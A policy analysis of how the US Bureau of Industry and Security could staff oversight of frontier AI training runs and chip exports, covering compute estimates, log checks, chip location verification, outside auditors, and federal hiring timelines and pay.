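BIS's engineers mostly work out what a piece of equipment can do and whether its export needs a license. Overseeing a training run also requires working out what a developer did with the equipment and what the finished model can do. That takes people who have trained or tested large models. BIS does not appear to have published how many it employs.

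### From a planned run to a decision

| Task | Evidence | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that someone plans a run | Developers' notices, chip orders, power contracts, intelligence | Industry and intelligence analysis |
| Estimate its size | Number and type of chips, duration, model size, amount of data | Experience of training large models |
| Check the developer's report | Chip inventories, electricity use, training logs | Data center engineering and machine learning |
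| Judge the tests and safeguards | Test results, security plans | Model testing, cybersecurity, biology and other weapons-related fields |
| Decide whether to act | All of the above | Law and national security policy |

Analysts can often spot a new data center early, because developers order chips and sign power contracts long before they switch on a large cluster. But a developer that already has the chips can start another training run without buying anything. An overseer would then have to learn about it from the developer, an employee or a cloud provider.

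### Estimating the size of a run

The usual estimate starts from the hardware:

*Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds*

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of its peak speed. If that peak is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as an Nvidia H100's in 16-bit arithmetic, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over its 7.8 million seconds. It passes 10²⁶, the threshold in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, after about 29 days.

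An inspector can count chips, and electricity records can help confirm the dates. The share of peak speed that the chips reached is harder to establish. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and a hardware failure can stop the whole run. At 30 percent of peak speed, the same chips would do 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and at 50 percent they would do 3.9 × 10²⁶. A reviewer needs to know which percentage is plausible for a given model and network.

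A second estimate starts from the model:

*Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate.

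If the developer reported only 20 trillion tokens, the second estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁶, leaving about 60 percent of the chips' work unexplained. The developer may have used the chips for abandoned experiments or another model, or it may have understated the training data. The reviewer can also cause a mismatch by counting every parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the correct figure for 50 trillion tokens would be 3 × 10²⁵.

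BIS and developers also have to count operations the same way. BIS's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would report a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ as 7.5 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

### Checking the developer's report

Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts. A developer that claimed to have run only 30,000 chips would have trouble explaining that much power use. But running a trained model to answer customers' questions also uses a lot of electricity, so power use cannot show that the chips were training a model.

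To check a developer's account of a training run, the reviewer needs the training logs. A developer trains a model in steps, adjusting it after each batch of data. With 16 million tokens in a batch, 50 trillion tokens take about 3.1 million steps, or one every 2.5 seconds over 90 days. If the log shows five seconds between steps, either the run took 180 days or the developer trained on half as much data as it reported. An experienced engineer would also look at how the model's prediction error fell over time. Sudden jumps may mark a restart, a change of data or a missing part of the log.

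Developers could fake a log. To test one, the overseer could pick a saved copy of the partly trained model, have the developer repeat an hour of training from that point, and compare the results. An hour is less than 0.05 percent of a 90-day run. Small differences are normal on large clusters, so the person comparing the results must know how much variation to expect.

### What an inexperienced reviewer would miss

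Chips calculate faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer in the example used 8-bit arithmetic and achieved 30 percent of the higher peak, the run would total about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A reviewer who assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak would estimate 3.1 × 10²⁶.

Experience with chip exports could make this mistake more likely. BIS's usual measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so an H100 gets about the same score in both formats. The 2024 proposal counted every operation equally, whatever the bit length, so an engineer who applied the export formula to a training run would get the wrong total.

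Splitting a run between sites can make it look smaller than it is. Suppose the developer spreads its 100,000 chips over five data centers. Each site does about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so an inspector who visited only one of them would conclude that the run was below the threshold. Slow links between sites waste some of the chips' time, but developers can reduce the loss by having each site train separately for a while before it shares its changes. A reviewer could look for signs of a split run by checking for regular transfers of model weights between sites and comparing the sites' training schedules.

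Developers also keep training a model after the main run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a grading system scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks like ordinary customer use, so a reviewer could easily leave it out. If the main run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10²⁵, only the total would exceed 10²⁶. BIS's proposed definition of training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the proposed regulation did not say whether developers had to add the stages together.

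A model can often solve harder problems if it spends more computing power on each one. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 1 trillion parameters that works through 1 million tokens uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Solving 50 million such problems would use 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a reportable training run. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this use, and a model below the threshold may become dangerous when someone runs it with enough computing power.

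### Judging tests and safeguards

A developer might report that its model succeeded at a hacking task in only 10 percent of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The 10 percent figure also depends on whether the testers gave the model useful software tools and how long they let it work. A reviewer with no experience testing models might accept the figure without asking about any of this.

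Interpreting other results takes specialists in the danger being tested. The 2024 proposal covered tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find software flaws or copy itself. A biologist can say whether the model's instructions would help someone in a laboratory, but may not know how to get the model's best answer, so biologists and machine-learning experts have to work together. A cybersecurity specialist also has to judge whether the developer's safeguards could stop a capable thief from copying the model weights.

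Officials might then do nothing, ask for more tests, warn other agencies or try to restrict the model. BIS has little power over domestic training, so a restriction would usually need another legal basis. Technical staff would still have to explain how sure they are of their findings. An estimated total between 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations is precise enough to show that a run passed the threshold, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

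### BIS's technical staff

In mid-2025, BIS had 33 technical staff who determined whether goods needed licenses, the closest thing to a published count of its experts. BIS did not break down the 33 by field, but it described the 19 people it wanted to add in 2026 as engineers, chemists and biologists. Some of its chemists and biologists might be able to help judge weapons-related tests, although BIS wanted the additional staff for export cases.

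These staff already have a full workload. According to GAO, BIS made 3,411 license determinations in 2023, up from 2,222 in 2013. That averages about 103 for each of the 33 staff, or two a week, and some may also review license applications. An internal assessment in March 2024 found that the bureau needed more technical experts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has started to ask for machine-learning skills. A 2026 vacancy notice for senior engineers lists AI model development and performance evaluation among the duties, alongside chips, encryption, lasers and optics. The duties in BIS's *General Engineer* notice include evaluating machine-learning algorithms and the systems that supply their data. These are the right subjects for someone reviewing a training run.

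But an applicant could get either job without having trained a model, because experience with gas turbines or hypersonics qualifies as well as experience with AI. For a separate engineering post, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts experience in semiconductors, lasers, AI or machine learning. All three notices require an engineering degree or an equivalent background. A computer science graduate would ordinarily also need a year of supervised engineering experience or another qualification, such as a passed engineering exam. This requirement could exclude people who have spent years training models in industry.

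The notices do not show whom BIS hired. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the bureau has also lost technical staff, including senior engineers who left in early 2025. BIS has requested 38 engineers and technical experts for 2027, which would raise the count from 33 in mid-2025 to 71 if everyone else stayed. But it wants them for enforcement cases, and Kessler did not mention training runs when he described the request to Congress.

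### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

BIS came closest to overseeing domestic training runs in September 2024, when it proposed that developers report them every quarter. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, had directed the Commerce Department to collect this information. BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024, and the proposed regulation would have made the reporting permanent.

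The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. It allows the government to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS argued that the armed forces would come to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know who could build them and whether they were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare defense companies for enemies who used such models. The argument is straightforward for questions about how many developers and clusters the country has. Tests of whether a model can copy itself are less directly linked to defense supply, and a court might have been more skeptical of that link.

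Two activities would have triggered a report:

- Training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of 10²³.
- Acquiring, building or coming to possess a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,000 in 8-bit. The proposal did not specify the format, so BIS would have had to decide which applied. The cluster and training-run triggers also covered different developers. A developer with 30,000 H100s would be below the cluster threshold in either format, but could pass the training-run threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak.

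The proposed regulation would have required developers to email BIS each quarter about any activity it covered, including plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests. Developers would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and 7 days to answer any follow-up. The regulation would not have let BIS stop or delay a run.

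Under quarterly reporting, a training run could be nearly over before BIS learned of it. Suppose a developer decided on July 20, five days after a deadline, to start a 90-day run on August 1. It would first report the run on October 15, six weeks after the run passed the threshold and about two weeks before it ended. The answers to BIS's questions might not arrive until mid-November, after training had ended. Most developers probably plan large runs further ahead, but reinforcement learning or a second run on an existing cluster could begin at short notice.

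BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the thresholds, and noted that virtually every model then in use had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It estimated that the companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours for each quarterly report. If BIS took as long to read the reports as the companies took to write them, it would need fewer than three full-time reviewers. Review could easily take longer, since the reviewer has to find out what the developer left out.

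In its *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $5.6 million for the scheme, including funding for three staff, all trade and industry analysts. Of that sum, $4.8 million would have gone to outside services. BIS acknowledged that it still had to obtain the technical expertise, and it apparently intended to buy much of it from outside. It also proposed cutting $3.9 million from contracts for other Defense Production Act surveys, so its total spending on outside survey work would have risen by less than $1 million.

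The scheme never took effect. Congress did not provide the increase BIS had requested for 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The increases BIS requested for 2026 and 2027 included nothing for reports on training runs. BIS still lists Defense Production Act surveys among its duties, so it could probably send developers another survey while that law remains in force.

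A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to tell BIS when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. OICTS would have read those reports, looked for threats and passed them to intelligence and law enforcement agencies. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the office was focusing heavily on connected vehicles and needed no extra money.

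### Whether BIS needs its own machine-learning experts

BIS can reasonably reply that its main work requires other skills. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that writing chip controls takes deep knowledge of the semiconductor supply chain and that enforcing them takes expertise in China's economy. Citing a House committee, it notes that BIS at one point had only one Mandarin speaker, and later two. Another Mandarin speaker would be more useful for tracing a shell company in Shenzhen than someone who has trained a language model.

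The reply is strong for smuggling cases and most license applications, but weaker where a rule depends on how useful a chip is for AI. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits BIS set on processing speed in 2023, but gave it fast memory, which often matters more than processing speed when a model answers questions. The government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025. Someone who understood how models run could have pointed out the weakness while BIS was writing the limits.

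BIS's newer rules also cover how AI compute is used. A reviewer who has to tell recommendation software from language-model training, or check what happened to model weights in a Chinese data center, needs some of the same skills as an overseer of domestic training runs. The bureau therefore needs at least a few machine-learning specialists for export controls alone, and would need more if it also oversaw domestic training.

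BIS could also borrow experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security risks. The Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's largest computers and employ weapons scientists with security clearances. Intelligence agencies may know about foreign training runs that no developer would report. BIS could build on its existing work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State on a committee that considers which new technologies to control.

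Borrowing experts suits occasional, difficult jobs. BIS might need a weapons biologist to work on test results for only two weeks a year, which would not justify a permanent post. Borrowing is less suited to routine review, because the lending agency would need the same people for its own work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has relied on voluntary agreements with developers, who might share less if its staff also helped BIS investigate them. Some national laboratories also work with the leading developers and would have to keep those projects separate from their work for BIS.

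Sharing files with outside experts would be another obstacle. Other departments already have trouble seeing BIS's background reports on foreign buyers, and training reports would be harder to share. The Defense Production Act forbids disclosure of confidential business information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defense. BIS would need clear rules on which outside experts could see a developer's logs, especially at the national laboratories, because private contractors operate most of them.

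Someone at BIS would also have to know when to call for help. An unexplained gap between two compute estimates is easy to overlook in a quarterly report, and a team of three trade analysts might never calculate the estimates at all. A small permanent group with experience training and testing models could do the first review and send the hardest cases to borrowed specialists or outside auditors.

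## What software, chip tracking and outside auditors can do in place of staff

BIS could oversee more AI chips without hiring if software, the chips themselves or private companies did part of the work. This would save staff the most time on finding problems, but they would still have to judge each finding and act on it.

### The bureau's own computer systems

License files and background reports on foreign buyers are spread over several BIS and Defense Department systems. GAO found that Energy Department reviewers do not always know when BIS has written a report on a buyer, so they may not look for it.

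BIS told GAO that it would help to let documents pass from BIS's system into the Defense Department's and to build one classified portal for all reviewers. The Defense Department would have to make any changes to its own system, so a larger BIS budget would not pay for all of this work.

BIS requested $3.5 million for 2025 to begin modernizing its systems, but Congress kept its total funding flat. The bureau does not appear to have published a list of what it has bought since. Kessler has a license-checking system, and work on automated targeting tools had begun by March 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that BIS needs better technology more than anything else. The foundation wants BIS to use machine learning to process license requests and spot odd trade patterns as they happen, but does not say how much this would cost.

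BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. If software saved an hour on each, it would do the work of roughly 19 licensing officers, assuming each spends 1,600 hours a year on applications. That is more than the 15 officers known to have left. If each officer costs $308,000 a year, the same as the engineers in the 2027 request, 19 would cost about $5.9 million, and a $3.5 million system would pay for itself in about seven months. The full modernization would cost more, since the $3.5 million was only meant to begin it.

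A language model could plausibly save an hour per application by reading a Chinese company register, listing the owners and comparing the size of an order with the buyer's electricity supply. That would be especially useful to a bureau with so few Mandarin speakers. An officer would still need to check the answer, because a mistake about who owns the buyer could send chips to the wrong company. Faster reading would not speed up applications that are waiting for Kessler.

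Software can search only the records BIS has, and those are incomplete. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in a discussion at CSIS that the bureau still lacks complete information on goods leaving other countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. This gap is serious for AI chips because smugglers often send them through Southeast Asia. Exporters use only about half of their approved licenses, so license files do not reliably show even what leaves the United States. Borman wants more data and enough people to pull it together.

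### A chip registry and location checks

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains. BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

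A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and the owner would update the entry when the chip moved. Processing these updates would take little government time. If owners moved or resold 5 percent of a million chips each year, in lots of 100, BIS would receive 500 updates, which would take 250 hours at half an hour each. But a smuggler could leave the old address in the registry, so BIS would need a way to check the entries.

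Location verification does this by timing a signal. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

*Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal can go 100 kilometers and back in a millisecond. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 kilometers from Singapore. That rules out the Chinese province of Hainan, which is more than 1,500 kilometers away.

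A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a reply after 30 milliseconds could come from southern China or from a busy network in Malaysia. Smugglers can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. They also cannot have a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China unless they extract the chip's key.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compares these timed signals, or pings, with other ways of locating chips, including video inspections and inventory software. Only pings and physical inspections met its standards for accuracy and security. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This strongly supports pings, although the simulations depend on assumptions about how smugglers would respond. CSET warns of significant shortcomings and recommends using inspections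 to follow up leads.

A software-only system for verifying chip locations would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The network would need between 39 and 500 landmarks, according to a CSET estimate cited in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*.

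### How many people the alerts would need

If the registry held one million chips and the system flagged 0.1 percent of them each month, BIS would get 1,000 alerts a month. If an analyst spent four hours on each, checking the registry and questioning the owner, the reviews would take 4,000 hours a month. An analyst who works 1,600 hours a year has about 133 hours a month, so BIS would need 30 analysts. At $308,000 each, they would cost about $9.2 million a year, far more than IAPS's estimate for the technology.

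The number of analysts BIS needs depends heavily on how the system treats chips that miss a check. BIS could not ignore missed checks, because a smuggler's easiest response to tracking is to disconnect the chip. But chips also miss checks when they break, sit in storage or run on a network with no internet connection. If 1 percent of chips missed their check each month, BIS would have ten times as many alerts. It could reduce that number by repeating failed checks automatically and by treating all the chips in a server as one alert.

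| Chips flagged each month | Alerts if each chip counts separately | Analysts | Alerts if eight-chip servers count once | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 | 125 | 4 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 1,250 | 38 |

The last two columns assume that all eight chips in a server fail together. BIS would have to run a trial to find out how realistic these rates are.

Inspectors could check the chips without pings, but they would cover much less. If the million chips were spread over 1,000 sites and each visit took five staff days, inspecting every site once a year would take 33 people, each spending 150 days a year on visits. Monthly visits would take 400 people. With pings, 30 analysts could follow up monthly checks of every chip. Tracking would therefore let the same staff cover much more, but BIS would have to add staff to use it, because it now inspects only a small fraction of these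 sites.

Some alerts would also need a visit. If 5 percent did, BIS would have 600 extra inspections a year. At 15 thorough data center checks per officer a year, the inspections would take 40 officers, as many as BIS wants to add abroad in 2027. If 1 percent of alerts became criminal or civil cases that took 180 hours each, they would occupy another 12 agents.

Location pings would not replace the people who read customer records, because they don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a group with ties to China.

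### The Chip Security Act and the 2027 defense bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These reports would give BIS more leads to read. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

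The deadline looks achievable, since the checks Avellar selects in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* could be in place in about a year. But the bill lets Commerce choose the mechanism, and that choice would largely determine how many staff BIS needs. Pings would produce alerts, while periodic site audits would need inspectors. Company statements would need almost no staff but would be the easiest to fake. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so operators could prepare for them.

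CSET would let companies choose a method at first, and BIS could later require the best one. During that trial, BIS would need engineers who can judge several competing systems. CSET also recommends that an outside body certified by BIS run the landmarks. BIS would then not have to operate a worldwide network, but it would still have to certify the operator and check its work.

In July 2026, supporters moved to add the act and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach them and that congressional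 leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the provisions have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text.

The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. A ban is easier to administer than case-by-case licensing, but it would not reduce smuggling and could make smuggled chips more valuable.

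Nvidia has been more open to chip tracking in private than in public. Its representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the company could implement tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

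Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Yet in September 2026 Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the defense bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). A company can believe that tracking is possible and still oppose a law that requires it, especially if the law might make foreign customers distrust its chips.

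After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Verifying a chip's location with pings requires neither. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the act forbids them. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the act as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips working outside an approved area.

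The R Street Institute raises a stronger objection. The key that identifies a chip sits in a protected area that also keeps customers' data safe, and connecting this area to a tracking network could give hackers a new way in. Attacks on the landmarks could also disrupt the checks. Because the danger depends on the design, BIS has good reason to test a system on a small number of chips before requiring it on a million.

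Tracking would also miss many chips that smugglers have already moved. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers sent over 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. A firmware update could add location checks to chips already sold, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, in which an advanced chip would need a license to operate. BIS would have fewer silent chips to investigate if unlicensed ones did not work. But wrongly refusing a license could shut down a lawful customer's data center, so the licensing body would need staff on call to correct errors within hours.

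### Rewards for informants and leads from researchers

An employee of a smuggling firm can tell an agent in an hour what might take months to find in shipping records. BIS already has authority to pay informants, and a Senate committee has endorsed rewards for reports of illegal chip exports.

BIS could pay informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, someone who exposed the violations behind the $252 million Applied Materials settlement would have received between $25 million and $76 million. But the small trading firms that do most AI chip smuggling may never pay their fines, so a share of the penalty would attract few tips about them. A fixed payment for each chip that agents recover would work better. Congress would have to provide the money, because BIS does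 not keep the penalties it collects.

Paying rewards for tips would add work for BIS before it saved any. If BIS received 500 more tips a year and spent eight hours on each, it would need two or three more analysts. If 50 of those tips became cases that took 180 hours each, the cases would occupy five agents. That would be a good use of the agents' time if the tips were better than the leads already waiting, and they may be, because an informant can often say which documents to look for.

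Outside researchers also produce leads, at no cost to BIS. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that American authorities were already examining. However, researchers cannot issue subpoenas, and BIS agents have to obtain the original records before they can bring a case.

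### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies can see who pays for computing power, where users log in and how long their chips run. BIS's November 2026 rule includes customer checks that shift much of the first review to these companies. Many of them can afford the work. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that many multinationals have larger export compliance teams than BIS does.

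BIS would need 20 people to read the records of every operator with Chinese customers, using the earlier high estimate of 150 such operators and 20 staff days for each. If every operator instead filed a standard report, BIS could read the full records of a random fifth and spend one day on each of the others, which would take 720 staff days, or about five people. The saving of 15 posts would last only if BIS punished false reports, because operators earn money from the customers they are supposed to refuse.

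Companies might also report too much. Banks protect themselves by sending the US government millions of reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can follow up. BIS could limit this by asking for specific facts, such as a customer's ultimate owner and the number of chips it rents, and letting companies decide whether to report general suspicions.

### External auditors under the White House accord

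Outside auditors could help more with training runs, where the government has few people who can read a developer's records. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

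In early December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so they may choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

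The accord would take little work off BIS, because it concerns the safety of models and most of the bureau's staff deal with exports. Audits could still reduce the number of people the government would need if it began to oversee training runs.

Paying the auditor gives the audited company influence over the result. If the company also chooses the auditor and can replace it, the auditor may lose its contract after a harsh report. An auditor that specializes in the six signatories has few other clients. Accounting had the same problem when Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors.

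Having companies pay their auditors also has advantages. The government does not have to fund the audits, and a developer may show more to a contractor bound by secrecy than to an agency that could punish it. The government could keep these benefits and reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditor, setting a fixed term and having developers pay into a common fund. The auditor could also send its full report to the government and the company's board at the same time.

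Officials would then need to judge how far to rely on a favorable report. An auditor may have confirmed only that a company followed its own standards, which could be weak. The auditor may have tested the public model while the company used a stronger one internally, or read the company's test results without repeating any of the tests. A reviewer who has trained and tested models would ask about these gaps and know which tests to run again.

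If each audit took 4,000 hours, six would take 24,000, or a year's work for 15 government employees. If outside auditors did the audits instead, and officials spent 200 hours reading and questioning each report and repeated a tenth of the auditors' work, they would need 3,600 hours, the work of just over two full-time employees. Two people could not cover machine learning, cybersecurity and biology, so the government would probably need about six specialists who split their time between audits and other work.

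## Hiring and paying technical staff in the federal government

Congress can create a post by passing a budget, but BIS may need one to two years to fill it with a special agent who can run a case alone. A machine-learning engineer can become useful sooner but is harder to recruit, because the law caps most federal salaries well below what AI companies pay.

### From an approved post to useful work

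The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. The office (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, wants to cut the average to 80 days. In its *Time-to-Hire data*, OPM counts from the day a manager confirms the need for a hire to the new employee's first day.

Special agents take longer to hire because of their security clearances. About 80 percent of the workers the government vets can start on a preliminary determination, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). This early decision, based on fingerprints and other quick checks, takes about 24 days for high-risk posts. But the Bureau of Industry and Security requires new agents to have a completed Top Secret clearance, with access to sensitive intelligence,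 before they start.

High-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took 205 days from start to finish in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and a projected 146 in the third, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). These figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs reported an average of 243 days for all Top Secret cases, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that follows. All of these figures call for caution because GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate. Waits could lengthen again, since the main investigating agency's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter.

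Agents then need basic training at a federal center in Glynco, Georgia, unless they have already had it. The course takes about 12 weeks, according to the Office of Export Enforcement (2023). Homeland Security Investigations trains its agents for about 22 weeks, including a second course specific to the agency.

The table combines these figures. In it, everything before vetting takes 77 days, the 101-day average minus 24 days for a preliminary determination. The periods of supervised work and the engineer's month of training are assumptions.

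| Stage | Special agent | Machine-learning engineer who starts on a preliminary determination |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, announcement and selection | 77 days | 77 days |
| Vetting before the first day | 146 to 243 days | 24 days |
| Training | 84 days | 30 days on export rules |
| Supervised work | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Total before the first independent case or review | 16 to 25 months | 7 to 10 months |

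If Congress enacts the 2027 budget at the end of March, agents whom BIS begins recruiting in April would start running their own cases between August 2028 and May 2029. Chip smuggling cases have taken months or years to produce charges, so the first charges from these agents' cases could come in 2030.

In its 2026 request, BIS assumed that recruits would start much sooner than the agents in the table. It expected 226 new enforcement positions to provide 176 full-time equivalents in the first year, which means the average recruit would work more than nine months of that year. If recruitment began on October 1 and every recruit waited as long as the agents in the table, the positions would provide only 28 to 88 full-time equivalents. Some of the positions were not for agents, and some recruits might already have clearances, but BIS could reach 176 only if most recruits started very quickly.

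New agents also take up the time of experienced ones, whose duties include training junior investigators. If each of the 290 agents requested for 2027 needed one day a week of an experienced agent's time, the roughly 150 existing agents would spend nearly 40 percent of their working week on training. The bureau's capacity for investigations could therefore fall before it rises. Hiring in smaller groups would disrupt investigations less but spread the growth over several years.

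BIS can avoid most of the wait by recruiting agents from the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations, who already have clearances and training. BIS's *Criminal Investigator Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertised a senior investigator's post for just one week in April 2026 and required a year of high-level experience, such as investigating export violations or leading operations against illegal technology buyers. An experienced recruit might start taking cases within four months. But if the recruit had been investigating chip smuggling at the FBI, the government as a whole would gain little.

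A machine-learning engineer could start on unclassified license files without a full clearance, but could not see intelligence on foreign buyers or training runs until the clearance came through. If BIS required a Top Secret clearance before the first day, as it does for agents, the total hiring time would rise to between 11 and 18 months, and few people with offers from AI companies would wait that long.

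### Federal pay and its cap

Most BIS staff are on the General Schedule, a government-wide pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* gives the rates for Washington, which include a locality payment of 33.94 percent.

| Grade | Lowest salary | Highest salary |
|---|---|---|
| GS-13 | $121,785 | $158,322 |
| GS-14 | $143,913 | $187,093 |
| GS-15 | $169,279 | $197,200 |

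The cap is $197,200, and GS-15 staff reach it at the sixth step. After that, promotion to a higher step brings no raise.

Special agents earn more than engineers in the same grade because criminal investigators receive a 25 percent supplement. To qualify, they must work, or be available to work, an average of at least two extra hours a day, according to OPM's *Availability Pay*. Two hours is 25 percent of an eight-hour day, so the supplement pays for the longer hours at the normal rate. A limit on earnings reduces the supplement for some senior agents.

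BIS agents also have special rates, which OPM can set above the General Schedule where agencies struggle to recruit or keep staff. OPM's director included the agents in a 3.8 percent raise for 2026, when most federal employees got 1 percent (Kupor, 2026, *2026 Special Rates for Certain Additional Law Enforcement Personnel*). A new GS-13 agent in Washington therefore earns about $156,000 with the supplement, compared with $121,785 for a new GS-13 engineer.

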